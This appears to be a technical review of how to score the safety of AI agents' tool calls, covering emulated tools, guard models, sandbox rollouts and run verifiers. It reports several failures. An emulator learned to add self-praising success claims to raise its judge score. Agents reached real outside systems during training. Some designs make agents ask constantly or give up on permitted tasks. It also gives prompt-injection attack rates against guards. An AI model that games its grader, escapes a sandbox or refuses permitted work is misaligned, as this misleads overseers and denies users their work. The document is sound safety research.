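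Chen doesn't claim that tolls make an agent's behaviour safer. An agent that faces them might shift its risks elsewhere, and it may refuse the task if it has no less risky way to do it.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), a companion paper, applies the idea to database changes, refunds and recorded customer-service runs. It reports that the reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 across four environments, a factor of 22, so developers probably can't copy a budget from one setting to another. The program also deducts its cautious estimate of the loss even if no loss occurs, so an agent can run out of budget before anything has gone wrong.

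### Who sets the loss, and what if it's too high?

For a purchase, the price and the return fee are a starting point for setting the penalty. For a deleted file or a leaked message, someone has to judge how bad the harm is. Anthropic graded recorded sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change to local files, 7 is harm such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is company-wide harm that nobody can reverse. Such a scale ranks harms but doesn't show how much worse one is than another. Multiplying the scores by probabilities would treat leaking a company's entire source code (a 10) as only 1.4 times as bad as deleting some database rows (a 7).

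The user usually knows best how large the loss from a mistake would be. Ordering the wrong printer cartridge is a nuisance in an office with a spare, but much worse for a student with a deadline that night. But nobody will estimate the loss for every tool call, so developers will probably set defaults for broad classes of actions and let users adjust a few, such as a spending limit. Chen adds that whoever runs the agent shouldn't be able to change the safe default after seeing the penalty, since they could then pick one that makes the penalty small.

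The figure matters because it sets both thresholds. With a cost of 0.1 for asking and a careful user:

| Loss from a wrong order | Ask if the chance of error exceeds | Give up above this chance, if there is no one to ask |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 6.7% | 67% |
| **8** | 1.1% | 11% |
| **80** | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| **800** | 0.012% | 0.12% |

Suppose the true loss is 8. A developer who sets it at 0.5 gets an agent that doesn't ask about a hasty order. If the agent also can't review the cart, it places an order worth 0.55 when asking would have been worth 0.90. A developer who sets it at 800 gets an agent that asks even about a reviewed order, which loses only 0.01 if the user answers carefully. Setting the figure too high is therefore the smaller mistake when a careful user is there to answer, but if there is no one to ask, the same agent gives up on an order worth 0.91.

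Asking too often can also leave the user with no protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which people do because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. If penalties are too high, the agent may therefore ask so often that the user turns off its questions, including the few that mattered.

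## Can emulated tools label dangerous calls without running them?

Setting a penalty for expected loss requires an estimate of how often a call goes wrong, but counting mistakes in real payments would cost somebody money. With emulated tools, a language model writes the reply a real bank might give when the agent sends a payment, so no money moves. Another language model can then read the run and judge which calls were dangerous.

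### How ToolEmu works

Ruan and colleagues presented ToolEmu, the best-known system of this kind, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). A developer writes a specification of what each tool does, which arguments it takes and what it returns, but the tool needs no working code. When the agent calls the tool, a language model called the emulator reads the specification and the run so far, then writes a plausible result.

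An ordinary emulator would mostly write uneventful results, so dangerous situations would be rare. ToolEmu also has an adversarial emulator, which receives a list of things that could go wrong in the test case and fills in details that make them possible. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a friend, the contact list might contain two people with the friend's name. At the end, one language model rates how safe the run was. Another rates how helpful it was, because an agent could be perfectly safe by doing nothing.

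ToolEmu has 144 test cases and 36 toolkits with more than 300 tools, according to *Breaking Agents* (2024), which reuses the emulator. In the test cases, the user means no harm but leaves out something important. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which also uses ToolEmu, lists toolkits for bank accounts, health records, smart locks and traffic control.

Human reviewers judged that about 69 of every 100 failures ToolEmu found were realistic. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives its false positive rate as 31.2%.

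*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) ran the 144 cases with four agents, using GPT-4o as both emulator and judge. Without a safeguard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted unsafely in 37% of cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 58% each, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 67%. All four models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

### From a judged run to step labels

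ToolEmu's judges score whole runs, but a step reward needs a score for each call. In an invented example, a user writes, "Pay Anna the £60 for the concert tickets," to an agent that can search contacts, read messages and send payments.

| Step | What the agent does | Emulated result |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Searches the contacts for "Anna" | Two matches: Anna Keller and Anna Kowalski |
| **2** | Sends £60 to Anna Keller | Payment sent, new balance £412 |
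| **3** | Tells the user that Anna has the money | None |

The judge marks the run as unsafe because the agent guessed the recipient. The first unsafe call is the payment in step 2. The developer keeps step 1 and its result, then has the emulator continue with other calls in place of the payment.

There is a catch, which is that nobody has yet decided which Anna sold the tickets. The emulator makes this up if the agent opens the messages. If the agent never looks, nothing in the run makes the payment right or wrong, so the judge can call it a guess but not an error. To get around this, the developer can put the answer in the emulator's instructions, naming Anna Keller in half of the runs and Anna Kowalski in the other half. With the values from the cartridge example (1 for a right payment, −8 for a wrong one and −0.1 for asking), ten runs of each alternative might give:

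| Call in step 2 | Right payments out of 10 | Average score | Score minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send £60 to Anna Keller** | 5 | −3.5 | −2.97 |
| **Search the messages for "tickets"** | 10 | 1.0 | +1.53 |
| **Ask the user which Anna** | 10 | 0.9 | +1.43 |

The average scores estimate *Q* the same way Choudhury's averages do, but with emulated rollouts. The last column can serve as the step label.

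Wang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from a safe run and replacing the agent's call at a pivotal step with a harmful one. This gives them a safe and an unsafe run with the same beginning. They then cut the runs at the step where the danger arises, label the state after the last remaining call, and list the tools the agent used in the unsafe part as the ones to withhold. The pairs are clean, but somebody chose the harmful calls, and an agent's own mistakes may look different.

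The first unsafe call can also come later than the real mistake. An agent that logs in as an administrator to change one setting has done no damage yet, but its next error could be much worse. Wang and colleagues therefore use three labels for states:

- **Safe:** no available action can cause a catastrophic failure.
- **Critical:** nothing has gone wrong, but at least one action could cause such a failure.
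- **Unsafe:** the failure has happened or the agent can no longer avoid it.

If the definition were taken literally, nearly every state with a payment tool would be critical, because the agent could always send the money to a stranger. In practice, the labels depend on which steps people or models mark as risky in the recorded runs.

### Judging a call by its history

Emulating several alternatives before every call would slow an agent down. A developer can instead train a guard model on labelled steps, so that it judges each proposed call directly.

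*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a dataset of proposed tool calls labeled "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Each example contains the available tools, the user's request, the run so far and one proposed call. The runs come from agents working on four existing collections of safety tests. The dataset has 2,193 training examples and 7,188 test examples.

The guard model, TS-Guard, writes a short analysis and then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to instructions an attacker planted, and how safe the call is. In training, its reward starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 for each wrong judgment.

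If controversial calls count as unsafe, TS-Guard correctly labeled 84.8% of calls from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful requests, and 91.7% from AgentDojo, a collection of planted instructions. It correctly labeled 95.0% from a third collection, but some of its training examples came from other domains in that collection. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call from AgentDojo but flagged so many safe ones that only 55.7% of its labels were correct.

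A guard can stop the run when it finds a dangerous call, or it can return its analysis to the agent and let it try something else. Mou and colleagues found that the second approach kept the agent more useful. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| **TS-Guard, stopping the run** | 1.0% | 20.8% |
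| **TS-Guard, returning its analysis** | 1.2% | 42.8% |

TS-Guard's explanation seems to matter as well as its safety rating. In a test with a smaller agent, 7.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent received TS-Guard's full output, compared with 26.0% when it received only the rating.

TS-Guard covers only some of the dangers that a step reward has to handle. In TS-Bench, every unsafe call comes from a malicious user or an attacker. The payment to the wrong Anna involves neither, so a guard trained on these examples is unlikely to flag it. The guard's reward also drops by the same third whether it misses an unsafe deletion or raises a false alarm about a harmless search.

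### Predicting the next state first

SafeMCP, a guard model by Wang and colleagues, also covers honest mistakes and runs on the server that provides the tools. For each proposed call, it predicts the resulting state, labels that state as safe, critical or unsafe, and lists the tools that would be dangerous in the next step. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call. Otherwise, it lets the call run and hides the listed tools from the agent for the next step. After the search for Anna, SafeMCP could hide the payment tool for one step, which would give the agent a reason to read the messages.

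Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. It first learned to predict the next state and to list unsafe steps that might follow. It then learned from 2,000 worked answers, divided equally among the three labels, which a teacher model wrote with access to the correct label and the true next state. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the right label and for a good list of tools to withhold. Apart from constants that shift the two errors, the error in that list is

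$$g=\mu\ln\!\left(e^{\alpha_S F_S/\mu}+e^{\alpha_U F_U/\mu}\right)$$

where *F<sub>S</sub>* measures the dangerous tools that the model left available, *F<sub>U</sub>* measures the safe tools that it withheld, and α<sub>S</sub> and α<sub>U</sub> weight the two errors. With a small μ, *g* is close to the larger weighted error. The reward falls smoothly as *g* rises, so a list with one mistake still earns something. When Wang and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward instead, the agent did no better at avoiding harmful requests on AgentHarm, but its score on harmless ones fell from 0.69 to 0.59. An all-or-nothing reward seems to make the guard withhold too much.

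On ToolEmu's test cases, SafeMCP changed the results as follows:

| Agent | Safe runs, without → with SafeMCP | Helpful runs, without → with SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 42% → 99% | 25% → 22% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 42% → 98% | 17% → 15% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 63% → 94% | 54% → 42% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 33% → 85% | 7% → 7% |

The most capable agent lost more than a fifth of its helpful runs, the largest drop of any agent. Without the first training stage, the share of safe runs for GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 80%, so learning how the environment behaves probably helps. But that stage taught two skills, and the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from predicting the next state.

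One published failure resembles the case of the two Annas. After a search for a guest returned an ambiguous result, SafeMCP failed to withhold the email tool. It then blocked the email, which would have sent someone's access history to the wrong person.

These results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues used ToolEmu's tools to make the training data, though with different requests. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tests not used in training, the average safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%. That is a large improvement, but it leaves far more unsafe behaviour than the table shows.

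### How well do language models predict what a call changes?

ToolEmu and SafeMCP both rely on a language model to predict what a tool call does. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the state before the call, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. Liu and colleagues then ran the code and compared the results with the predictions.

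When a call changed nothing, all seven models predicted the state correctly in at least 99% of cases. When a call changed something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. Their accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five. Reasoning before answering did not help much, since the five models with published figures still scored between 19% and 25% on calls that changed something. Emulated tools are therefore less reliable for calls that could do lasting harm than for reading and searching, where a developer hardly needs the labels.

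The scoring is strict, and some of the errors don't matter for safety. A prediction fails if one timestamp is off by a second, though no model can know exactly when the code will run. Such unpredictable values appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 predicted about 19% of these calls correctly, and would reach only about 42% if every failure involving such a value counted as a success.

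Leaving out new records is a more serious error. When a call with three or more changes should have added records and the models predicted its effects wrongly, they left out those additions in 68% to 79% of cases. Side effects are often new records, such as a log entry, a notification or an extra booking, so an emulator is likely to miss them. Four of the models still predicted the tool's reply perfectly in at least half of their failures on such calls, so an agent or a judge that reads only the reply would not see the error.

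Some models also made up rules. One call added three wildlife observations to a database, and the real code accepted them. Three models predicted a rejection for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid, and a fourth described the observations as duplicates. If an emulator invents a safeguard like this, a dangerous call looks harmless because the tool appears to refuse it.

Liu and colleagues made the task easier than ToolEmu's in one respect, because they supplied the full state and the code. ToolEmu's emulator has only a specification and the run so far, so it also has to keep track of earlier changes. But it can invent any starting state. For example, it doesn't matter whether a real user knows two people called Anna, as long as the payment changes the balance correctly.

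*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test, in which models predicted the results of real actions in seven settings, including tool calls, terminals and phone apps. A judge scored each prediction by comparing it with the real result. The best model, which the Qwen Team had trained for this task, averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Models scored lowest on factual accuracy. The scores are the judge's ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. The judge was the strictest of three candidates, but all three ranked the models in nearly the same order.

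### Why the failure rates are not probabilities

An adversarial emulator creates problems more often than they occur in ordinary use. Suppose 2% of real payment requests involve two contacts with the same name, but the emulator creates such a pair in 80% of runs. An agent that guesses between them is wrong half the time, so it sends money to the wrong person in 40% of emulated runs and 1% of real ones. If each mistake has a loss of 8, the expected loss is 3.2 in the emulator and 0.08 in reality. The threshold for asking is 1.1%, as it was for the cartridge, so an agent using the emulated rate would ask before every payment, even though the real rate is below the threshold.

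The label for step 2 is more reliable, because once the agent has seen two Annas, guessing between them is risky however rarely the situation occurs. Comparing calls from the same state therefore removes some of the distortion, but not all. The 50% error rate came from the developer's instructions, whereas a user who pays Anna Keller every Friday probably means her.

A developer with records of real use could correct for the first distortion by weighting each situation by its real frequency. Here, each run with two Annas would count one fortieth as much as it does in the emulator. The developer would still have to guess the frequency of situations that never appear in the records. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents by simulation, interprets its failure rates more modestly, as a measure of how susceptible an agent is rather than how often deployed agents fail.

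It isn't clear whether emulation overstates danger overall. *Breaking Agents* points out that real tools may have safeguards that the emulator leaves out, such as a bank's check on a new recipient, which would make failures more common in emulation than in real use. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that, for similar risks, more realistic tests report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones. The tests also differ in other ways, so realism may not explain the gap.

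### When the emulator and the judge share a mistake

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the tool results, to judge the runs and, in some tests, to act as the agent. Suppose such a model wrongly treats a deletion tool as one that moves files to a trash folder. When the agent deletes a folder, the emulator reports that the files are in the trash, and the judge rates the deletion as causing no lasting harm because nothing in the run reveals the error.

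To test the judge, Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the results again. The scores on ToolEmu changed by no more than about 0.01, so the verdicts don't depend much on which model reads the run. But both judges read results that GPT-4o wrote, so the test can't reveal errors in those results.

They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human reviewers, two of the paper's own authors, on 144 ToolEmu runs. The two sides agreed on safety in 97.9% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.657. If each verdict was either safe or unsafe, these figures imply that one side found 3 unsafe runs and the other found the same 3 plus 3 more. Nearly all the runs were safe, so the high agreement is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o recognises dangerous ones.

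Training an emulator on a judge's ratings can teach it to make unsupported claims of success. The Qwen Team based part of its model's reward on a language model's ratings. The model learned to add phrases to its predicted results saying that the operation had succeeded and all the fields were correct, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the team had a program check some of the predictions directly and gave no credit for self-praise where the content had to match exactly. In a safety test, an emulator that adds such phrases could report that a payment had gone to the right person when it hadn't.

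### Replacing the emulator with code

Several newer projects give up some of ToolEmu's flexibility for accuracy. *Gecko* (2026) still uses a language model as the emulator, but it first checks each call's arguments and keeps a separate estimate of the task's state. This should help when the emulator fails to carry an earlier change forward, but less when it predicted that change wrongly.

Other work replaces the emulator with a program. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) converts real MCP servers into Python functions, testing them during the conversion, because language models that imitate tools hallucinate and lose track of state. Each function always handles the same call in the same state the same way.

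A program can still behave differently from the tool it copies. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked this for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. For each call, it recreated the real tool's starting state and ran the simulated tool on it. Simulations based only on the documentation gave generic error messages. Adding observations of how the real tools behave roughly tripled the similarity between the simulated and real responses. ToolEmu's emulator also works from written descriptions, so the refusals and warnings that often lead an agent to stop may be equally generic.

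*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) criticises ToolEmu for relying too heavily on model-written results and argues for tests in working software. Such software takes more effort to set up, which limits how many tools a developer can cover. The Qwen Team argues that real environments can't be used for some professional work because the operations are irreversible or the software is private.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using emulated tools to find suspicious calls across hundreds of tools, then replaying some of those calls in a resettable copy of the real software. The replays should also include calls that the judge labelled safe, because checking only the suspicious ones would find false alarms but no missed dangers. Rare misses take many replays to find. If 1% of the calls labelled safe are dangerous, the developer has to replay about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least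 one.

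## How can steps be labelled by exploration when the consequences are real?

A developer can measure the value of a step directly if they have working software for the agent to act in. They let the agent take the step, run it to the end of the task several times, and average the results. Every run has to start from the same state, so this fails for steps that can't be undone, such as sending a message or charging a card. These are also the steps where a wrong label does the most damage.

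### Averaging needs the same state more than once

Choudhury's rollouts all start at the beginning of the game and never go back to an earlier point, so outcomes can be averaged only when the same state happens to recur. The program requires the whole history to match exactly, and such repeats are fairly scarce even in a text game. When Choudhury trained a version on comparisons between actions from the same state, far fewer states were usable. On a live shop page with changing prices and adverts, most histories would occur only once, so the label for a hasty "Place order" would be either 1 or −8, when the true value is 0.55.

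Suppose a developer can return to the checkout page at any time and wants to know whether the agent should order at once or review first. In the cartridge example, ordering at once is worth 0.55 and reviewing first is worth 0.91, but single results vary so much that the developer needs about 140 rollouts of each action before the difference is twice its standard error. In the real shop, that would mean buying nearly 290 cartridges, of which eight or nine would be wrong. Returning the cartridges would recover most of the money but would not restore the original state, because the account would now have a long history of orders and returns.

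### Restoring a whole computer

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to return to any turn of a coding agent's run. Each attempt has its own small virtual machine, and after every turn the program saves the machine's disk together with the agent's context. The two have to match, because if only the context goes back, the agent may try to install a package that is already there. Restoring just the project folder isn't enough, because installed packages and build files are often elsewhere on the disk.

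Saving every turn is practical because each checkpoint stores only the parts of the disk that changed. SPROUT also doesn't save the machine's memory. It forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends. SPROUT saves checkpoints between turns, not between tool calls, which limits their use for step labels. If the agent reads a file and deletes a folder in the same turn, rollouts from the checkpoints can estimate the value of the whole turn but not of each call.

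SPROUT mainly uses its checkpoints to rescue failed attempts. When both of the first two attempts at a task fail, the agent reads the test results, chooses turns to return to, and writes a different next turn for each branch. Three branches from each of the two attempts bring the group to eight. The guided branches should succeed more often than the agent would without guidance, so their average would overstate the value of the state they started from. If at least one of the first two attempts succeeds, the branches continue without guidance, and their average is a fair estimate of that value.

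Liu and colleagues used these groups to train a model with 27 billion parameters, and compared it with one trained by ordinary GRPO, in which every attempt starts from the beginning:

| Share of tasks solved | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard** | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| **DeepSWE** | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

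The average lead over ordinary GRPO was 13.9 percentage points, and each training step took 39.5% less time. Part of that lead came from ordinary GRPO making the model worse on two of the three tests. The comparison also changes several things, including where the branches start and what feedback the agent gets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of restoring states.

Other systems save memory as well as the disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) does this while the agent waits for the language model's reply, so the checkpoint adds little or no delay. It can start many copies from any saved point in a run, which rollout labelling requires.

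These methods can restore only what is inside the machine. *Belayer* (2026), a system for resuming training after a failure, is explicitly meant for sandboxes that prevent writes outside the container. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached real outside systems during training or testing, so a developer can't assume that a sandbox is sealed.

*Planarian* (2026) also tries to cover the state of remote services that the agent has changed, even if a service offers no way to save a checkpoint. Its rollback restores the environment but leaves the agent's context as it was, including what the agent learned from failed attempts. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but it is a drawback for labelling. An agent that has just seen a wrong order is more likely to check the next one, so the second rollout no longer measures the same hasty click. DeltaBox avoids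 this problem because the agent runs inside the sandbox, so a rollback restores the agent too.

### Copies of banks, shops and mailboxes

A developer can build a substitute for the outside service and label a payment or an email by running rollouts there. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) train agents on 20 tool servers that they wrote themselves, with 343 tools for banking, email, shopping and other fields. They call these servers live environments, though they aren't real companies' services. Each rollout gets its own session, so one agent's transfer doesn't change another's balance, and every session starts from the same known state.

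Unlike emulated tools, these servers run code and keep real records, so a transfer fails if the agent has already spent the money. Tools that write data, such as transfers and the shop's checkout, therefore run in full during training, at no risk to anyone.

The reward, however, pays no attention to what a write does. It is a weighted sum of five parts:

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{valid}}+0.5\,R_{\text{cover}}+0.15\,R_{\text{eff}}+0.2\,R_{\text{name}}+0.1\,R_{\text{arg}}$$

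*R*<sub>valid</sub> is the average result, over the agent's calls, of checking whether each call names a real tool, has the right kinds of arguments and runs without an error. *R*<sub>cover</sub> is the share of the reference solution's calls that the agent made in a permitted order. *R*<sub>eff</sub> penalizes calls beyond a budget of about one and a half times the length of the reference solution. *R*<sub>name</sub> is the share of the agent's calls whose tools appear in the reference solution, and *R*<sub>arg</sub> is the share of argument values that match the reference solution.

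Suppose the reference solution is a single transfer with two arguments, the recipient and the amount. If all calls run without errors, the formula gives:

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| **Transfers the right amount to the right person** | 1.30 |
| **Transfers the right amount to the wrong person** | 1.25 |
| **Searches the messages, then makes the right transfer** | 1.20 |
| **Makes the right transfer, then deletes a saved contact** | 1.20 |

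Paying the wrong person reduces the score by 0.05, half as much as looking up the right one. An agent that guesses between two people called Anna averages 1.275, so this reward would teach it to guess. It also penalises an unrequested deletion no more than an unneeded search. The result for guessing is different if the reference solution includes the lookup, because skipping it then loses half of *R*<sub>cover</sub>. Abdelaziz and colleagues start many of their tasks from chains of two to five tools, so the reference solution may often include the lookup.

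Their training improved all four models they tried, by 3.5 to 6.8 points on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. But no experiment compares running the tools with using stored or emulated replies. The closest experiment removed *R*<sub>valid</sub>, the only part of the reward that depends on running the calls. One model then scored 5.2 points lower on a test of multi-step tool calls but 2.1 points higher on τ²-bench. *R*<sub>valid</sub> also checks names and argument types, so neither change shows what running the calls contributed.

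### Grading clicks that nobody makes

Labelling steps with rollouts takes many runs, even where the rollouts are safe. With 8 candidate actions at each of 20 steps and 16 rollouts per candidate, one task takes 2,560 runs. He et al. planned the same number for all of PRO-CUA's training, with 256 runs in each of 10 rounds.

One approach saves runs by collecting states separately from scoring actions. The agent works on live websites while a program records each page it reaches. Later, the agent proposes several actions for each recorded page, and a grading model scores them. The program doesn't execute these actions. It marks each action's target on the screenshot, and the grading model has to predict what would happen next.

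One experiment varied only the source of the reward, training every version on the same states from successful runs. On the same web test, the untrained model solved 27.5% of tasks. Training with a fixed rule that rewarded only the action from the successful run raised this to 34.7%, and training with two different grading models raised it to 36.6% and 36.8%. PRO-CUA's full training also used states from failed runs, where a fixed rule has no correct action to copy, and reached 42.4%. Learning from failures therefore probably mattered more than the grader's judgement on the other states. None of these experiments compared the grades with rollouts, so the accuracy of the imagined results is unknown.

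The two graders also differed in strictness. One approved about half of the proposed actions and the other more than 70%, yet the trained agents performed almost equally well. He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's comparison within each group, which removes the effect of a grader's general leniency. This doesn't apply to a penalty for expected loss, which needs the actual chance of a mistake. A grader that rates every order as 10 percentage points safer than it is would still rank the orders correctly but make many risky ones look free of risk.

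The grading instructions don't mention harm, but they tell the grader to reject an action if a strictly better alternative exists. A developer could therefore change the labels for hasty orders by adding to that rule that losses count.

This approach could label "Place order" without a purchase if the run stopped once the agent had filled the cart and reached the checkout. In PRO-CUA itself, though, the agent carries out its own choices while it collects states, with a setting that makes those choices more varied, and only the additional candidates are not carried out. Stopping at the checkout would also leave no states from after an order, so the agent couldn't practise cancelling a wrong one.

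### Searching up to the point of no return

An agent on a live site can still try steps that it can reverse. WebOperator, the search method of Dihan and colleagues, explores these first and delays actions that change stored data. To recognise such actions before running them, it assumes that pressing Enter or clicking a button might change data, unless the button has a label such as "back" or "search". Scrolling and clicking links count as safe. After an action, the program inspects the browser's network requests to check whether its guess was right.

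Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to change data. Delaying a harmless click does little damage, so these false alarms are tolerable. Missing an action that does change data is worse, and the 37% figure doesn't measure how often that happens. For example, a link that cancels a subscription would pass the first check, and the second would detect the change only after it had happened, if at all.

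To return to an earlier page, the program opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page that has its own address and repeats the remaining steps. Before each step, it compares the page with a saved description and stops if they don't match. This raised the success rate from 58.7% to 60.0% on 155 tasks, a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. The second tab connects to the same server, not to a copy of the website, so repeating a click that changes data changes the real data.

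A search that backtracks could label reversible steps by trying several from the same page. It can get a result for at most one destructive action, because running one makes it impossible to return and try the others. WebOperator therefore keeps only the highest-scoring destructive action in its queue. If an agent places an order without reviewing it, for example, it might learn how that order turned out, but not how the same order would have gone after a review.

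### Learning which states the agent can leave

A reversibility label can itself come from exploration. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots with two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to bring the robot back to where it started. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its value *Q*<sub>reset</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the chance that it can still get back after action *a*. The program lets the forward policy act only if

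$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}$$

Otherwise, the reset policy takes over. If it repeatedly fails to get back, the program triggers a hard reset, which for a real robot requires a person to intervene.

In a small gridworld, making the veto stricter by raising *Q*<sub>min</sub> alone from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a task where a robot pushes a puck that can fall out of reach, the full method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned as much reward, although it learned somewhat more slowly. In another task, where a running robot could jump off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a higher reward, partly because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

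A shopping agent could use the same method to learn that it can empty a cart or restore a file from the trash. The method doesn't suit "Place order" because it assumes that the agent can return from at least one state in which the task is complete. If the agent can't cancel an order, no such state exists, and a strict veto would block every purchase.

The veto also has to learn from failures. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that *Q*<sub>reset</sub> may be wrong for states the robot has never visited, and that the reset policy can miss a dangerous state early in training. They therefore train several estimates and can block an action if any of them is too low. They expected this to reduce hard resets but also make the robot explore too little. A few early failures are acceptable with a puck because a person can pick it up, but nobody can undo an email that has exposed a salary list.

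### What a reset leaves out

When a program resets the copy after every attempt, deleting something doesn't lower the agent's reward unless the reward includes a penalty for it. SPROUT's reward, for example, depends only on whether the final software passes its tests. Resets also remove a natural form of feedback. On a real computer, deleting a user's notes might cause the agent to fail a later task, but in the copy the reset brings the notes back before the next attempt. A developer could restore some of this feedback by running several tasks in a row before each reset.

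Copying the environment would not help with effects on people. A copied mail server accepts and stores a message, but no client reads it and leaves. A copied shop delivers no cartridge, so nobody discovers that it doesn't fit. The developer can have a language model play the client, with the same risks as an emulated tool, or can set the loss by hand. In the second case, the rollouts measure how often mistakes happen, but the size of the harm is still the developer's estimate.

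### Missing labels

In the real world, the harm is real, but a careful agent avoids the actions that would reveal it. Suppose the loss from a wrong order is 8, so the agent places an order only if it estimates the chance of error at below 11%. Above that, giving up is better. If it wrongly estimates 20% for some kind of order, it never places one and so never learns that the estimate was too high. If it wrongly estimates 2%, it keeps ordering until enough users have lost money to show that the estimate was too low.

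The larger the loss, the more evidence the developer needs. The table takes the earlier thresholds for asking a careful user and adds the number of consecutive correct orders it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of error is below each one:

| Loss from a wrong order | Threshold for asking | Correct orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | 1.1% | About 270 |
| **80** | 0.12% | About 2,400 |
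| **800** | 0.012% | About 24,000 |

If the true chance of error equalled the threshold, about three of these orders would go wrong on average, whatever the size of the loss. Testing on real users could therefore cause several of the losses the developer wants to prevent. Nobody runs 24,000 trials of an action that might destroy a company's database, so the estimates are least reliable for the actions that could do the most damage.

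A developer can reduce the problem by combining several sources for the label. They can run rollouts in a resettable copy of the shop to measure how often a hasty click and a reviewed click go wrong from the same page. They can then use records of real orders and returns to estimate how common each situation is, and supply the size of the loss from a wrong order themselves. But the copy has to contain whatever makes real orders go wrong, such as similar model numbers or a warranty box that the shop ticks by default. If the copy's catalogue has only one printer cartridge, every hasty order will be correct, and the label for clicking without a review will be 1.

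## How are side effects and repairs scored in a recorded run?

Rollouts in a copy of a shop can show how often a hasty order goes wrong, but only after someone decides which runs went wrong. The record of a run usually consists of the agent's actions and a screenshot after each one. The order is fairly easy to find in this record, but an unwanted warranty may be visible in only one screenshot out of fifty, and a grader working from a list of the task's goals has no reason to look for it.

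### Points for the work, a verdict on the result

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built the Universal Verifier (April 2026) to grade recorded runs of web agents. A language model first reads the task, without seeing the run, and writes a rubric in which each criterion is worth a number of points. When the model wrote the rubric and graded the run in one go, it invented criteria to suit what the agent had done. The program then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and the model awards points. The process score is

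$$r_{\text{proc}}=\frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{most points possible on the criteria that apply}}$$

If a criterion turns out not to apply, such as reporting the price of a seat when there are no flights, it drops out of both sums. A separate outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise.

A rubric written beforehand can't list every way an agent might overstep. In one of the paper's examples, the user wanted to compare two shops' delivery times for a coolant sensor, but the agent put the sensor in a cart. To catch such cases, a separate pass searches the run for unrequested actions with material effects and adds them to the rubric as new criteria. A side effect almost always makes the outcome 0, but it lowers the process score only partly, depending on how serious it is.

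Suppose the rubric for the printer cartridge gives 2 points for finding the printer's model number, 3 for finding the matching cartridge and 5 for ordering it. Suppose also that the model sets an unwanted warranty at 2 points and an unwanted yearly ink subscription at 5, and the agent earns none of them:

| What the agent does | Points | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orders the right cartridge** | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
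| **Also buys the warranty** | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | 0 |
| **Also starts the subscription** | 10 of 15 | 0.67 | 0 |
| **Finds the cartridge out of stock and reports it** | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row follows from a rule that the process score doesn't penalise an agent for obstacles outside its control. Together, the two scores therefore distinguish a blocked agent from a careless one, which a pass-or-fail check can't do. Under the verifier's rule for purchases, an agent passes on both scores if it stops at the checkout because it has no permission to buy, but fails on both if it had permission and stopped anyway.

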